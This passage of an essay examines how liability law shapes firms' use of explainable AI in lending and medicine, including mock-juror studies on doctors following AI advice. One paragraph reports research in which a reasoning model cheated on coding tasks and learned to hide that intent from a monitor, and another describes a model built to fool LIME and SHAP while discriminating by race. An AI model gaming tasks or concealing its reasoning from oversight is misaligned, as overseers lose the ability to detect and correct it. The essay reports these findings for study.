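| AI Act explanation | A market surveillance authority, which anyone may complain to | Nothing under the Act itself |
| US due process | The person whom a state or local body deprived of liberty or property | Actual losses or a token sum, and legal fees |

For a single applicant, these amounts are small. If a vague notice delays her in correcting a credit report error and costs her $900 in extra interest, a lawyer will seldom take the case for that sum alone. An ECOA claim is more practical because she can also recover punitive damages and legal fees. Applicants can sue as a group, but the Act caps punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Under the GDPR, the larger threat is often a fine, which can reach €20 million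 or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In a due process case, the court may award only one dollar if the public body shows that it would have made the same decision after a fair procedure.

Breaking one of these duties seldom helps with a negligence claim. American claimants must show that the violation caused their harm, and a missing notice doesn't cause the refusal that came before it. Any later loss is usually financial, which negligence law rarely covers, and ECOA already provides compensation. The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars many negligence claims based on information in the notices it requires, unless the information was false and someone supplied it with malice or intent to injure. A due process violation doesn't establish negligence either, and the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that an official's carelessness alone does not violate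 due process.

In the EU, a claimant with a GDPR case has little need for negligence law. She must prove the violation, her harm and the link between them, but the company must then prove that it was in no way responsible to avoid liability. The AI Act has no similar damages claim, but national tort law might provide one. German law, for instance, makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law intended to protect others, and a claimant could argue that Article 86 of the Act is such a law.

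The GDPR may help tort claimants more by giving them evidence than by giving them explanations. Article 15 also gives people a right to copies of their personal data, including data that a company generated about them. Before deciding whether to sue, the European sepsis patient could request the risk scores the hospital stored that night. The product liability directive doesn't let him do this. In a 2023 case about a dentist, the CJEU held that a patient can get a free first copy of his records even if he wants them for a malpractice claim. But low scores would not explain why the alarm missed him.

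This route may narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse their access rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating changes to the GDPR in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If the final wording treats preparing a lawsuit as an abuse, the patient could lose his simplest way to find out what the alarm computed.

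## Has liability pushed firms toward models that can be explained?

Large American banks limit the complexity of their lending models, partly to keep them explainable. The legal pressure they describe comes from credit statutes and bank supervisors, not from tort claims. Doctors worry about being sued over AI, but in interviews they mostly asked for clinical guidelines and colleagues to consult. A hospital can provide these just as easily when the AI system is opaque.

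Tort law gives firms a reason to use explainable models and a reason to avoid them. An explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake before it injures a patient, so the hospital faces fewer claims, but it can also give an injured patient the proof needed to win a lawsuit.

### When the safer model costs more

In one version of the sepsis example, doctors catch 5 of every 13 patients the scorecard misses. Over a year, the invented hospital would then have 10 serious injuries with the opaque alarm and 8 with the scorecard. Suppose each successful claim costs $1 million, and 10 percent of patients injured under the alarm win their claims, compared with 30 percent under the scorecard, because any lawyer can add up the scorecard's points.

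| | Injuries per year | Victims who win | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque alarm | 10 | 10% | $1 million |
| Scorecard | 8 | 30% | $2.4 million |
| Opaque alarm, if courts presume fault | 10 | 60% | $6 million |

Under ordinary liability rules, the hospital saves $1.4 million a year by choosing the opaque alarm over the scorecard, even though the alarm injures two more people. If courts presume fault when a system is opaque, the scorecard becomes the cheaper choice once more than 24 percent of the alarm's victims win. If 60 percent win, the scorecard is $3.6 million cheaper.

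Higher damages would instead give the hospital more reason to prefer the alarm. At $5 million per claim, the alarm would cost $5 million and the scorecard $12 million. The hospital prefers the alarm because people harmed by it are less likely to win their claims. If 30 percent won in both cases, with damages at their original level, the alarm would cost $3 million and the hospital would choose the scorecard without any special rule for opaque systems.

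A presumption can also push the hospital towards the wrong tool. If doctors catch only 2 of every 13 misses, the scorecard injures 11 people a year and costs $3.3 million. That is far less than $6 million, so the hospital would switch to the scorecard and injure one more person a year. The EU's presumptions reduce this risk because opacity alone doesn't trigger them.

The hospital might also avoid the presumption cheaply. Suppose a vendor charges $50,000 a year for a program that prints reasons beside each alarm score, and courts accept the printout as an explanation. If the victims' success rate falls back to 10 percent, the hospital pays $1.05 million in total, less than half the cost of the scorecard. The alarm's mistakes would still injure 10 people a year unless the printed reasons helped doctors catch them.

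A company's incentive also depends on who receives the explanation. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have reason to give doctors explanations they can act on, but no similar reason to help patients. They offer no data, but the argument fits the medical example, since an explanation to the doctor might prevent an injury, while one to the patient afterwards mostly helps to prove a claim.

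### What lenders use

Lending is the best-documented sector for studying these incentives. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large US banks build and manage their own models. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote it with banks in a working group convened under a federal regulator's programme. The report therefore reflects the banks' own account, and it is better evidence of how they think about models than of how many banks use each kind.

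Lenders still widely use logistic regression, a traditional statistical method that gives each input a fixed weight. But banks are increasingly adopting machine learning because it can find more complicated patterns. For example, a missed credit card payment may be a weaker warning if the customer rarely uses the card. XGBoost, a common machine learning method, can add up the predictions of thousands of small decision trees. For credit decisions, banks generally don't use generative AI or models that keep learning after deployment, because they doubt they can manage the risks.

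Lenders have two ways to make a machine-learning model explainable. They can restrict the model, for example by limiting its number of inputs or requiring that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Or they can use a more complex model and analyze it with post-hoc tools. FinRegLab reports that most lenders combine the two in widely varying proportions. Some have a policy of keeping their models very simple, while others first test how much each restriction reduces accuracy.

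FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* shows why machine learning appeals to lenders. The most accurate model it tested was a machine-learning model that used both credit bureau records and data on money moving through applicants' bank accounts. That model also approved the most people at most levels of risk, while approving relatively few who later defaulted. A lender that restricts its model too tightly could lose some of this advantage. A post-hoc tool gives the lender an explanation without changing the model's predictions or reducing their accuracy.

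Traditional models can also be less transparent than they look. A bank's developers might include two of four slightly different measures of an applicant's highest credit card limit without really understanding what risk each one captures. FinRegLab notes that banks usually keep thorough documentation of the inputs they chose, but not of the ones they left out. Anyone can then see how the model calculates a score, but not why it uses those inputs rather than others.

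### Credit law, supervision or tort?

The *Framework* lists four kinds of legal requirement for lenders that use machine learning, and tort law is not among them. The four are notices explaining refusals, fair lending law, supervisors' expectations about managing models, and responsibility for outside vendors.

The notice duty affects models most directly, because a lender must work out which inputs counted most against each applicant. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the CFPB has told lenders they must still meet their disclosure duties when they use machine learning.

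Beyond asking for notices, supervisors expect a bank to show that its model relies on sensible relationships in the data and remains stable when conditions change. They also expect people who didn't build the model to test and challenge it. A bank therefore needs to understand the model as a whole, even if no applicant ever complains.

A comparison of banks with other lenders suggests that supervision affects which models lenders choose. Both have to send notices and can be sued. But nonbank lenders are not subject to the supervisors' guidance on managing models, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). According to the 2026 *Framework*, banks tend to prefer models with fewer inputs, while nonbanks may be more likely to use thousands.

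The comparison is rough because banks and nonbanks differ in other ways. Banks also have practical reasons to prefer smaller models. A model with too many inputs can learn accidental patterns in old data, and the bank has to keep every input accurate for as long as it uses the model.

Lending is good evidence that legal duties can influence which models firms choose, but weak evidence about tort. A rejected applicant usually suffers a financial loss that negligence law rarely covers, so lenders would have little reason to consider tort claims when choosing a model.

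### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

The case for post-hoc explanations is strongest if readable models are much less accurate. Hacker and colleagues looked for this trade-off in 2020 by training seven kinds of model to recognise spam among 5,574 text messages. They tested each model on 1,839 messages not used in training.

| Model | How it works | Correct | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
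| Neural network | Passes the text through many layers of calculation | 98.5% | 28 |
| Support vector machine | Combines weighted inputs | 98.3% | 31 |
| Naive Bayes | Compares how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary messages | 97.7% | 42 |
| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 97.6% | 44 |
| Decision tree | Follows a single series of yes-or-no rules | 96.5% | 64 |

The neural network made the fewest errors, but only about 3 fewer than the support vector machine. Naive Bayes, one of the easiest models to interpret, did slightly better than the more complex random forest. Its reasons are also easy to check. For example, the word "FREE" in capitals appeared 134 times in spam and once in ordinary messages. The single decision tree was also easy to interpret but made more than twice as many errors as the neural network.

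Spam is an easy test because a few words in a message are often enough to identify it as spam. A program that never labelled anything as spam would have been right 87 percent of the time. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that people need explanations most for harder problems, where complex models have a larger advantage. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a sepsis scorecard.

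The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is often no trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability. Her argument is most persuasive for records of meaningful measurements, such as a patient's pulse or a borrower's missed payments. It is less persuasive for photographs or conversation, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

Later evidence from lending partly supports her. The most accurate model in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* used machine learning, so more sophisticated methods can still improve predictions from financial records. But machine learning doesn't have to be opaque, and some of the banks in the *Framework* restrict their models enough to call them "inherently interpretable". How much a restriction reduces accuracy depends on the data, so some lenders measure the reduction before choosing a model. A lender that hasn't done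 this has little basis for claiming that it needed an opaque model.

### Why post-hoc explanations can disagree

Two popular post-hoc methods are LIME, which builds a simpler model to approximate the original, and SHAP, which measures how predictions change as inputs are left out. Lenders often group the inputs a tool identifies under broader "reason codes" before writing to the applicant. This makes notices easier to understand and reveals less about the model.

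Two methods of explaining a model's output can produce different reasons even when both calculate correctly. Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk if an applicant has paid her mortgage late, and another 20 if the mortgage is also large. Low income adds 12 points whatever the other factors. One method removes a single factor at a time and records how far the risk falls. Another, which is the basis of SHAP, adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each.

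| Factor | Removing one at a time | Averaging over every order |
|---|---|---|
| Late mortgage payments | 24 | 14 |
| Large mortgage | 20 | 10 |
| Low income | 12 | 12 |

If the lender gives two reasons, both methods pick late payments, but the first adds the size of the mortgage and the second adds low income. The applicant might draw quite different lessons from these notices. FinRegLab warns that mentioning the size of a mortgage could lead someone to pay it down while falling behind on other loans.

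FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested how well tools for explaining models' predictions work. They applied seven vendors' products and several free tools to four credit card models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with several hundred inputs. Nobody had a complete explanation of the complex models to check the tools against, so the team changed the inputs that each tool identified as important and checked whether the prediction moved more than when they changed other inputs.

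The best tools passed this test even on complex models, but the worst sometimes identified inputs that mattered less than others or that moved the prediction in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest for complex models, where a lender most needs a reliable tool. No tool was best at every regulatory task.

The better tools also agreed with each other more often, though not completely. Agreement rose when the researchers grouped similar inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. But broader groups make a notice less specific, so some of this agreement comes from giving the applicant less detail.

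These results are fairly encouraging for lenders that test their tools carefully. JPMorgan Chase, a major lender, helped fund the work, but the finding that some commercial tools perform badly is unfavorable to the industry. A company that only wants something to show a court has less reason to test its tools, and could try several and keep whichever gives the most convenient reasons.

Companies could also deliberately produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed how. Both methods explain a model's decisions by running it on altered records, many of which don't look like real people. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real records but applied a harmless rule to those it identified as altered. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule. A court that accepted such an explanation without testing the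 model on real cases could miss the discrimination.

Language models can write out their reasoning, but what they write may be incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often revealed the cheating in its written reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. A liability rule that punished companies only for faults revealed in their explanations could similarly lead them to leave those faults out without fixing them.

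A lender that wants to discriminate less may do better by comparing many models than by explaining the one it has. FinRegLab tested ways to narrow the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and others. When it identified the inputs most responsible for the gap and removed or adjusted them, the models became less accurate and barely any fairer. Programs that generated many alternative models produced much fairer ones, often with a smaller loss of accuracy.

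### What doctors want to see

Doctors face a more direct threat of tort claims than lenders do. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about explainable AI (XAI). Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, reported on 19 US physicians. The 19 probably include the original ten, because the labels and average interview length match and some of the same quotations appear in both papers.

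The researchers asked each doctor to imagine choosing a drug and dose for a hospital patient with help from AI. The doctors looked at a mock-up of a patient-records screen and described what they would do. They wanted four kinds of information:

- **Medical guidelines and published research.** They could check the AI's advice against the standards that a court would probably apply to them.
- **Their own hospital's guidelines.** These sometimes differ from national ones, and several doctors thought that following them offered legal protection.
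- **Material for explaining treatment to patients.** The doctors believed that patients who trusted them were less likely to sue.
- **People to contact.** They wanted to consult specialists and record the advice, and to know whether anyone auditing the AI was qualified.

An opaque system could come with all of this, because none of it requires doctors to follow the model's calculations. The doctors judged the AI's explanation together with everything else on the screen, and one said that they would doubt all of it if a drug risk were missing. Their fear of liability gives a software company more reason to add trustworthy references than to build a simpler model.

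That could still make patients safer. A doctor can reject a dangerous dose because it contradicts a guideline, even if she doesn't know why the AI suggested it. References are less useful when the guidelines don't cover the patient's situation or the AI has made a mistake about the patient.

The doctors were also unsure whether anything they typed or clicked could become evidence. They had to click through certain drug safety warnings and knew the hospital's software recorded their responses. Some wondered whether opening the AI's recommendation would create a similar record. One wanted to give feedback to improve the AI's advice for patients with several illnesses, but worried about ticking a feedback box and then having a bad outcome: "I don't know how this all goes down." Another would enter only text already in the patient's notes.

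A third doctor worried that noticing an error might create a duty to warn everyone else who used the system, and would email the hospital's medical director instead of using the feedback button. Email may be no safer legally, since a patient's lawyer can often obtain it too, but it would keep the report out of the system developers use to find and correct mistakes. Fear of liability could therefore make the AI harder to improve, even when the doctor is trying to protect patients.

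These interviews show what doctors fear, but not how courts would treat a feedback box. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes have little effect on how they perceive it. If so, a new liability rule might not change which tools doctors ask for, at least until someone explains the rule to them.

Fear of liability can also lead professionals to avoid AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people working in or studying medicine, law, journalism and public services. Several said that an AI system's mistakes were harder to identify or justify than a person's because the system gave no reasons. One lawyer pointed out that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert about a defendant's risk of reoffending but cannot cross-examine a risk score.

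Some interviewees preferred chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions. That makes a system easier to use, but a chatbot's answer may not reveal how it reached its original advice. A company could satisfy these users with a more conversational product that is no more explainable.

### Separating liability from other pressures

None of these studies isolates the effect of tort law on a company's choice of model. To do that, researchers could compare similar hospitals in places with different liability rules and see which AI systems they bought before and after the rules changed. They would also have to allow for differences in regulation, price and accuracy.

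Galasso and Luo studied US states that capped compensation for non-financial harm, such as pain and suffering, between 1985 and 2005. The caps, which reduced the threat of malpractice suits against doctors, were associated with 15 percent fewer medical device patents on average. The falls were largest in fields where patients sued most often.

Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who worried less about lawsuits wanted fewer devices that helped them manage risk, such as monitoring and diagnostic equipment. This is some evidence that liability can influence technology through the people who buy and use it, even if doctors misunderstand the details of the law. The caps did not seem to affect the highest-quality patents, so the loss to patients may have been smaller than the 15 percent figure suggests.

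Viscusi and Moore, whose work Galasso and Luo review, studied large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. Companies with higher expected liability insurance costs generally spent more on research and development, but the relationship became negative when those costs were very high. This is a correlation, so it can't show that liability caused the extra spending.

These findings make it plausible that stronger liability would increase demand for medical AI that prevents mistakes, but they don't show that hospitals would choose AI they could understand. A doctor who fears missing a case of sepsis might want a scorecard she can check, or an opaque alarm that misses fewer patients.

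## Does liability reward people for following the AI or for checking it?

Doctors at a hospital with an AI system decide many times a day whether to accept its output. Suppose a radiologist reads a brain scan as normal and the software flags bleeding. If she keeps her reading and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will tell the jury that she had a warning. If she defers to the software and it is wrong, she has abandoned a correct diagnosis. Legal scholars have made opposite predictions about which choice is legally safer for her, and since 2020 researchers have tested versions of the question on mock jurors.

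### Standard care or the better machine

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an AI. They covered eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows its advice. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that under current law the doctor faces liability only if she departs from standard care and an injury results.

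This protects a doctor who ignores good advice. If the AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug and she gives the usual one, the patient does worse but has no claim. For doctors, the "safest" use of AI is therefore to confirm what they already meant to do, which harms patients when the AI's recommendation was better. Gerke repeated the advice to use AI this way in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she expects that jurors may come to see following the AI as the reasonable choice.

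Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will make it the standard of care. A doctor who then overrides the machine takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because the machine was more likely to be right. Hospitals would need fewer specialists and train fewer, and new medical records would increasingly contain the AI's own diagnoses. If the AI regularly misdiagnosed one set of symptoms, there might be no data left from which anyone could learn the right diagnosis.

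They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by doctors. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor, and that doctors can make care worse by overruling the machine's correct diagnoses.

The two predictions differ mostly in timing. Price and his co-authors describe the law before AI becomes standard care, and Froomkin and his co-authors describe it afterwards. The change could be slow because the law protects minority schools of thought. Doctors would ignore unusual AI advice under the first prediction and follow it under the second, so neither gives them much reason to examine the advice closely.

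### A doctor who thinks only about liability

Wei and colleagues built a small mathematical model of over-reliance. A doctor gets a diagnosis from an opaque "Oracle" and either agrees or disagrees with it. The AI is right with probability *p*, and full liability costs her *L*.

She pays nothing if she agrees with a correct AI or disagrees with a wrong one. If she disagrees with a correct AI, she bears the full loss, −*L*. If she agrees with a wrong one, she can argue that she acted reasonably or that the product was defective, so she may share the loss with the manufacturer or escape it. Her payoff in that case is *X*, which lies between −*L* and 0. Her expected payoffs are

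agreeing: (1 − *p*)*X*

disagreeing: −*pL*

The two are equal when

*p* = *X* / (*X* − *L*)

and above that accuracy she does better by agreeing. If she bears half the loss, *X* is −*L*/2 and the threshold is (−*L*/2) / (−3*L*/2), or one third. With *L* at $1 million and an AI that is right 40 percent of the time, agreeing costs her 0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000 on average and disagreeing costs $400,000. She should follow a machine that is usually wrong. The threshold rises to one half if she bears the whole loss and falls to zero if the manufacturer does.

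Wei and colleagues acknowledge that regulators are unlikely to approve a tool that is wrong most of the time. The model is more informative about good tools, but there it leaves out what the doctor has learned from examining the patient. She needs to know how often the AI is right when the two of them disagree.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctor is right 93 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 40 percent of cases, so the patient is better off if the doctor trusts her own diagnosis. But 40 percent is above the one-third threshold, so she protects herself by following the AI. On these assumptions, liability favors the worse choice for the patient only if the doctor's accuracy is between 90 and about 95 percent. Below that range, following the AI is better for both of them,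 and above it, overriding the AI is better for both.

The payoffs are also open to challenge, particularly the assumption that a doctor bears the full loss *L* for rejecting a correct AI. If Price, Gerke and Cohen are right, a doctor who rejects the AI and gives standard care pays nothing, so the threshold for following the AI rises to 100 percent. If rejecting correct advice costs her a tenth of *L*, because standard care usually but not always protects her, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. The prediction that doctors will follow inaccurate AI depends almost entirely on this payoff, which Wei and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

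The model also doesn't let the doctor choose whether to consult the AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a rival model by Tinglong Dai and his colleagues, in which doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. In a highly uncertain case, where advice would be most useful, consulting the AI and then departing from its advice creates a legal risk. This result fits the advice to use AI for confirmation, but it assumes that the doctor can choose whether to consult the system, which she can't do if the hospital runs it on every scan.

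### If the AI gives reasons

Wei and colleagues then replace the Oracle with an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as a doctor would. If the doctor agrees with a wrong AI, she now bears the full loss instead of sharing it, because she could have seen the flaw in the reasoning. She still bears the full loss if she rejects a correct AI.

If she follows the AI every time, she expects to pay (1 − *p*)*L*. If she assesses each case herself, she expects to pay

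(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L* + *wpL*

where *d* is her chance of catching a wrong answer and *w* is her chance of rejecting a right one. Wei and colleagues set *d* = *kpE* and *w* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Here *k* is her diligence and *E* is the quality of the explanation, each on a scale that runs up to 1. With a perfect explanation, checking beats blind agreement for any doctor whose diligence is above 0.5.

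The table shows this calculation for an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, with *L* at $1 million and half the loss shared in the opaque case. It assumes that every error leads to a successful suit, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| AI system | What the doctor does | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Always agrees | $50,000 |
| Fully explained | Always agrees | $100,000 |
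| Fully explained | Checks, diligence 0.8 | $46,000 |
| Fully explained | Checks, diligence 0.7 | $64,000 |
| Half explained (*E* = 0.5) | Checks, diligence 0.8 | $163,000 |

Once the hospital has installed a fully explained system, both doctors do better by checking it. But the doctor with diligence of 0.7 would have paid less under the opaque system, where she could agree every time and share the blame. On these figures, a doctor gains from an explanation only if her diligence is above about 0.78. Wei and colleagues argue that the manufacturer does gain, because explanation moves responsibility to the doctor. Once a system is accurate enough for certification, they argue, its maker should therefore care more about explanation than about further accuracy.

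In the last row a mediocre explanation makes checking worse than blind agreement, because the doctor rejects too many correct answers.

All of this rests on a formula in which explanations help doctors catch errors. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* quotes the MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as warning that explanations can produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Her co-author Roxana Daneshjou said wrong answers with explanations were most likely to mislead the people with the least medical knowledge. In the formula, doctors also get better at catching errors as the AI becomes more accurate. The opposite is at least as plausible, since people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

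Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer solely responsible if the AI's explanation didn't match what it computed and a diligent doctor could not have noticed the mismatch. But somebody would have to prove the mismatch, and a doctor who tried would face much the same difficulty with evidence as an injured patient.

### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the 2019 prediction on about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system, an approved tool in routine use, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from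 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether a doctor was negligent.

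| AI recommended | Doctor gave | 2019 prediction | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | Not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | Not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | Liable | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
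| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | Liable | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who gave five times the normal dose on the AI's advice higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the normal dose. If jurors cared only about standard care, the top two rows would match and the bottom two would be lower. Following the AI's advice added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating, whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.68.

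Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because participants gave credit for standard care and for agreement with the AI. They also checked whether the averages hid two groups, one favoring standard care and the other favoring agreement with the AI. The ratings didn't split that way, and 77 percent of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint of importance.

The 2023 results follow the same pattern, and Tacconelli and colleagues treat them as a successful replication. But the AI's support added only 0.42 points among American participants, about a third of the 2020 effect. The new study recruited people through a different company and worded the question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes. It is still a reason not to rely heavily on the size of the 2020 effect.

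German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople. They rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice at about 6 whether or not the dose was standard, so the people most like court experts showed no sign of punishing an unusual treatment that the AI had recommended. The German public came closest to an exception, rating doctors who rejected nonstandard advice only slightly more favourably than those who accepted it.

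Tacconelli and colleagues report that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent in all three groups. They counted any difference of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, which is about 0.8 points for the Americans. That threshold is loose, because the gap they treat as important, between accepting and rejecting standard advice, was only 0.71 points in the same group. They also analysed only about half of the 2,291 Americans who took part, excluding those who did not finish or who failed attention checks, although real juries include inattentive people.

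Both papers conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. That is a mixed result for oversight. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) point out in their commentary, *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, that doctors who expect protection when they use AI are more likely to rely on it, even when its advice is counterintuitive.

### Missing what the AI found

A radiologist's case is more clear-cut than that of the cancer patient's doctor, who chose between two treatments, because the abnormality is either on the scan or not, and after the injury everybody knows which. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave mock jurors two such cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that 1,334 US adults answered one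 question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

In an earlier study, some participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality while working without AI. Others read that an AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed, or that the AI had missed it too, with or without a figure for how often the AI was wrong. A follow-up study of 282 people, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the same brain-bleed case but varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist first read the scan without the AI, then read it again. The exact counts come from the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

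| The radiologist missed the brain bleed, and... | Study | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| the AI had found it | 2025 | 72.9% |
| there was no AI | 2025 | 56.3% |
| the AI missed it too | 2025 | 50.0% |
| the AI missed it too, and participants knew its error rate | 2025 | 34.0% |
| the AI had found it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| the AI had found it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 2026 | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

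Disagreement from the AI hurt the radiologist far more than agreement helped. The drop from 56.3 percent without AI to 50.0 percent when the AI agreed with the radiologist is small enough to be chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality, compared with 63 to 66 percent when the AI had missed it or there was no AI.

These shares can replace the invented payoffs in the Oracle model if we treat them as a doctor's chances of losing in court. The doctor then has a 50.0 percent chance of losing after following a wrong AI and a 72.9 percent chance after rejecting a correct one. This puts the threshold at 50.0 / 122.9, or about 41 percent, which is much closer to the one third that Wei and colleagues' payoffs can give than to the 100 percent implied by the 2019 prediction. The figure is rough and comes from a single invented case, but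 it suggests that Wei and colleagues were right to assign a large penalty to disagreeing with the AI.

The error rate in the fourth row was a false-omission rate of 1 percent, meaning that 1 in 100 scans the AI cleared was abnormal. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI "is magic" and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits well with another result, that participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who had rejected the AI's finding if they knew that half of its alarms were false. It fits the 1 percent figure less well, because an AI with that error rate sounds very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, a careful person could have missed it too.

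In the 2026 study, a second reading lowered the radiologist's liability to roughly what it would have been without AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The study doesn't show whether jurors valued the extra reading or the fact that one reading came before the AI's result. A third version, in which both readings followed the AI's alert, could have separated these explanations.

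### What a doctor who fears a suit would do

A radiologist who took these results seriously would hesitate to clear any scan that the AI had flagged. If the flag is wrong, deferring to it usually means another test for the patient, and few people sue over that. If the flag is right, rejecting it can leave the patient with brain damage. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result. The mock jurors' answers already create an incentive for the over-reliance that Froomkin and colleagues feared, even though no court has declared AI the standard of care.

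When the AI clears a scan, a radiologist has more reason to check it herself. Half of the participants still blamed the radiologist for missing a bleed that the AI had also missed, so agreeing with the AI gives her little protection from blame.

The radiologist's easiest protection against liability is to read the scan before opening the AI's result and to record what she saw. This rewards independent checking, at least formally. But the patient in the 2026 story was no better off, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants gave credit for the procedure, and a hospital could presumably earn the same credit with a hurried first reading, whether or not a second reading catches more errors.

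Hospitals also have a reason to find out how often their AI is wrong. When a radiologist has overridden an alert, evidence that half of such alerts are false could help the defence, whereas a rate of 1 in 20 could help the patient's case. The experiments tested only figures that might help the radiologist, so they don't show how much an unfavourable one would hurt the defence.

Still, a doctor can sometimes lower her liability risk by overriding the AI. Tobia and colleagues stress that this risk depends on both the chance of harm and the chance of losing a suit after harm. Suppose she is confident that the AI is wrong about a patient, and that overriding it would cut the chance of serious injury from 10 percent to 4 percent. Even if her chance of losing a suit after an injury rose from 50 to 73 percent, her overall risk of liability would fall from 5 percent to about 3 percent.

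### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

The figures in these experiments all come from people who read a short story alone and answered questions about it, without deliberating. After discussion, a group in which 53 percent lean towards the patient could go either way, but one in which 75 percent do would probably side with the patient, so a real jury might magnify the difference that a second reading makes. Real jurors would also hear opposing experts, who might tell them that radiologists often dismiss the AI's alerts or that radiologists should never do so. The German physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

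Most malpractice suits settle, but lawyers settle them with a likely verdict in mind. There are few real verdicts to compare. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and described the case law as sparse.

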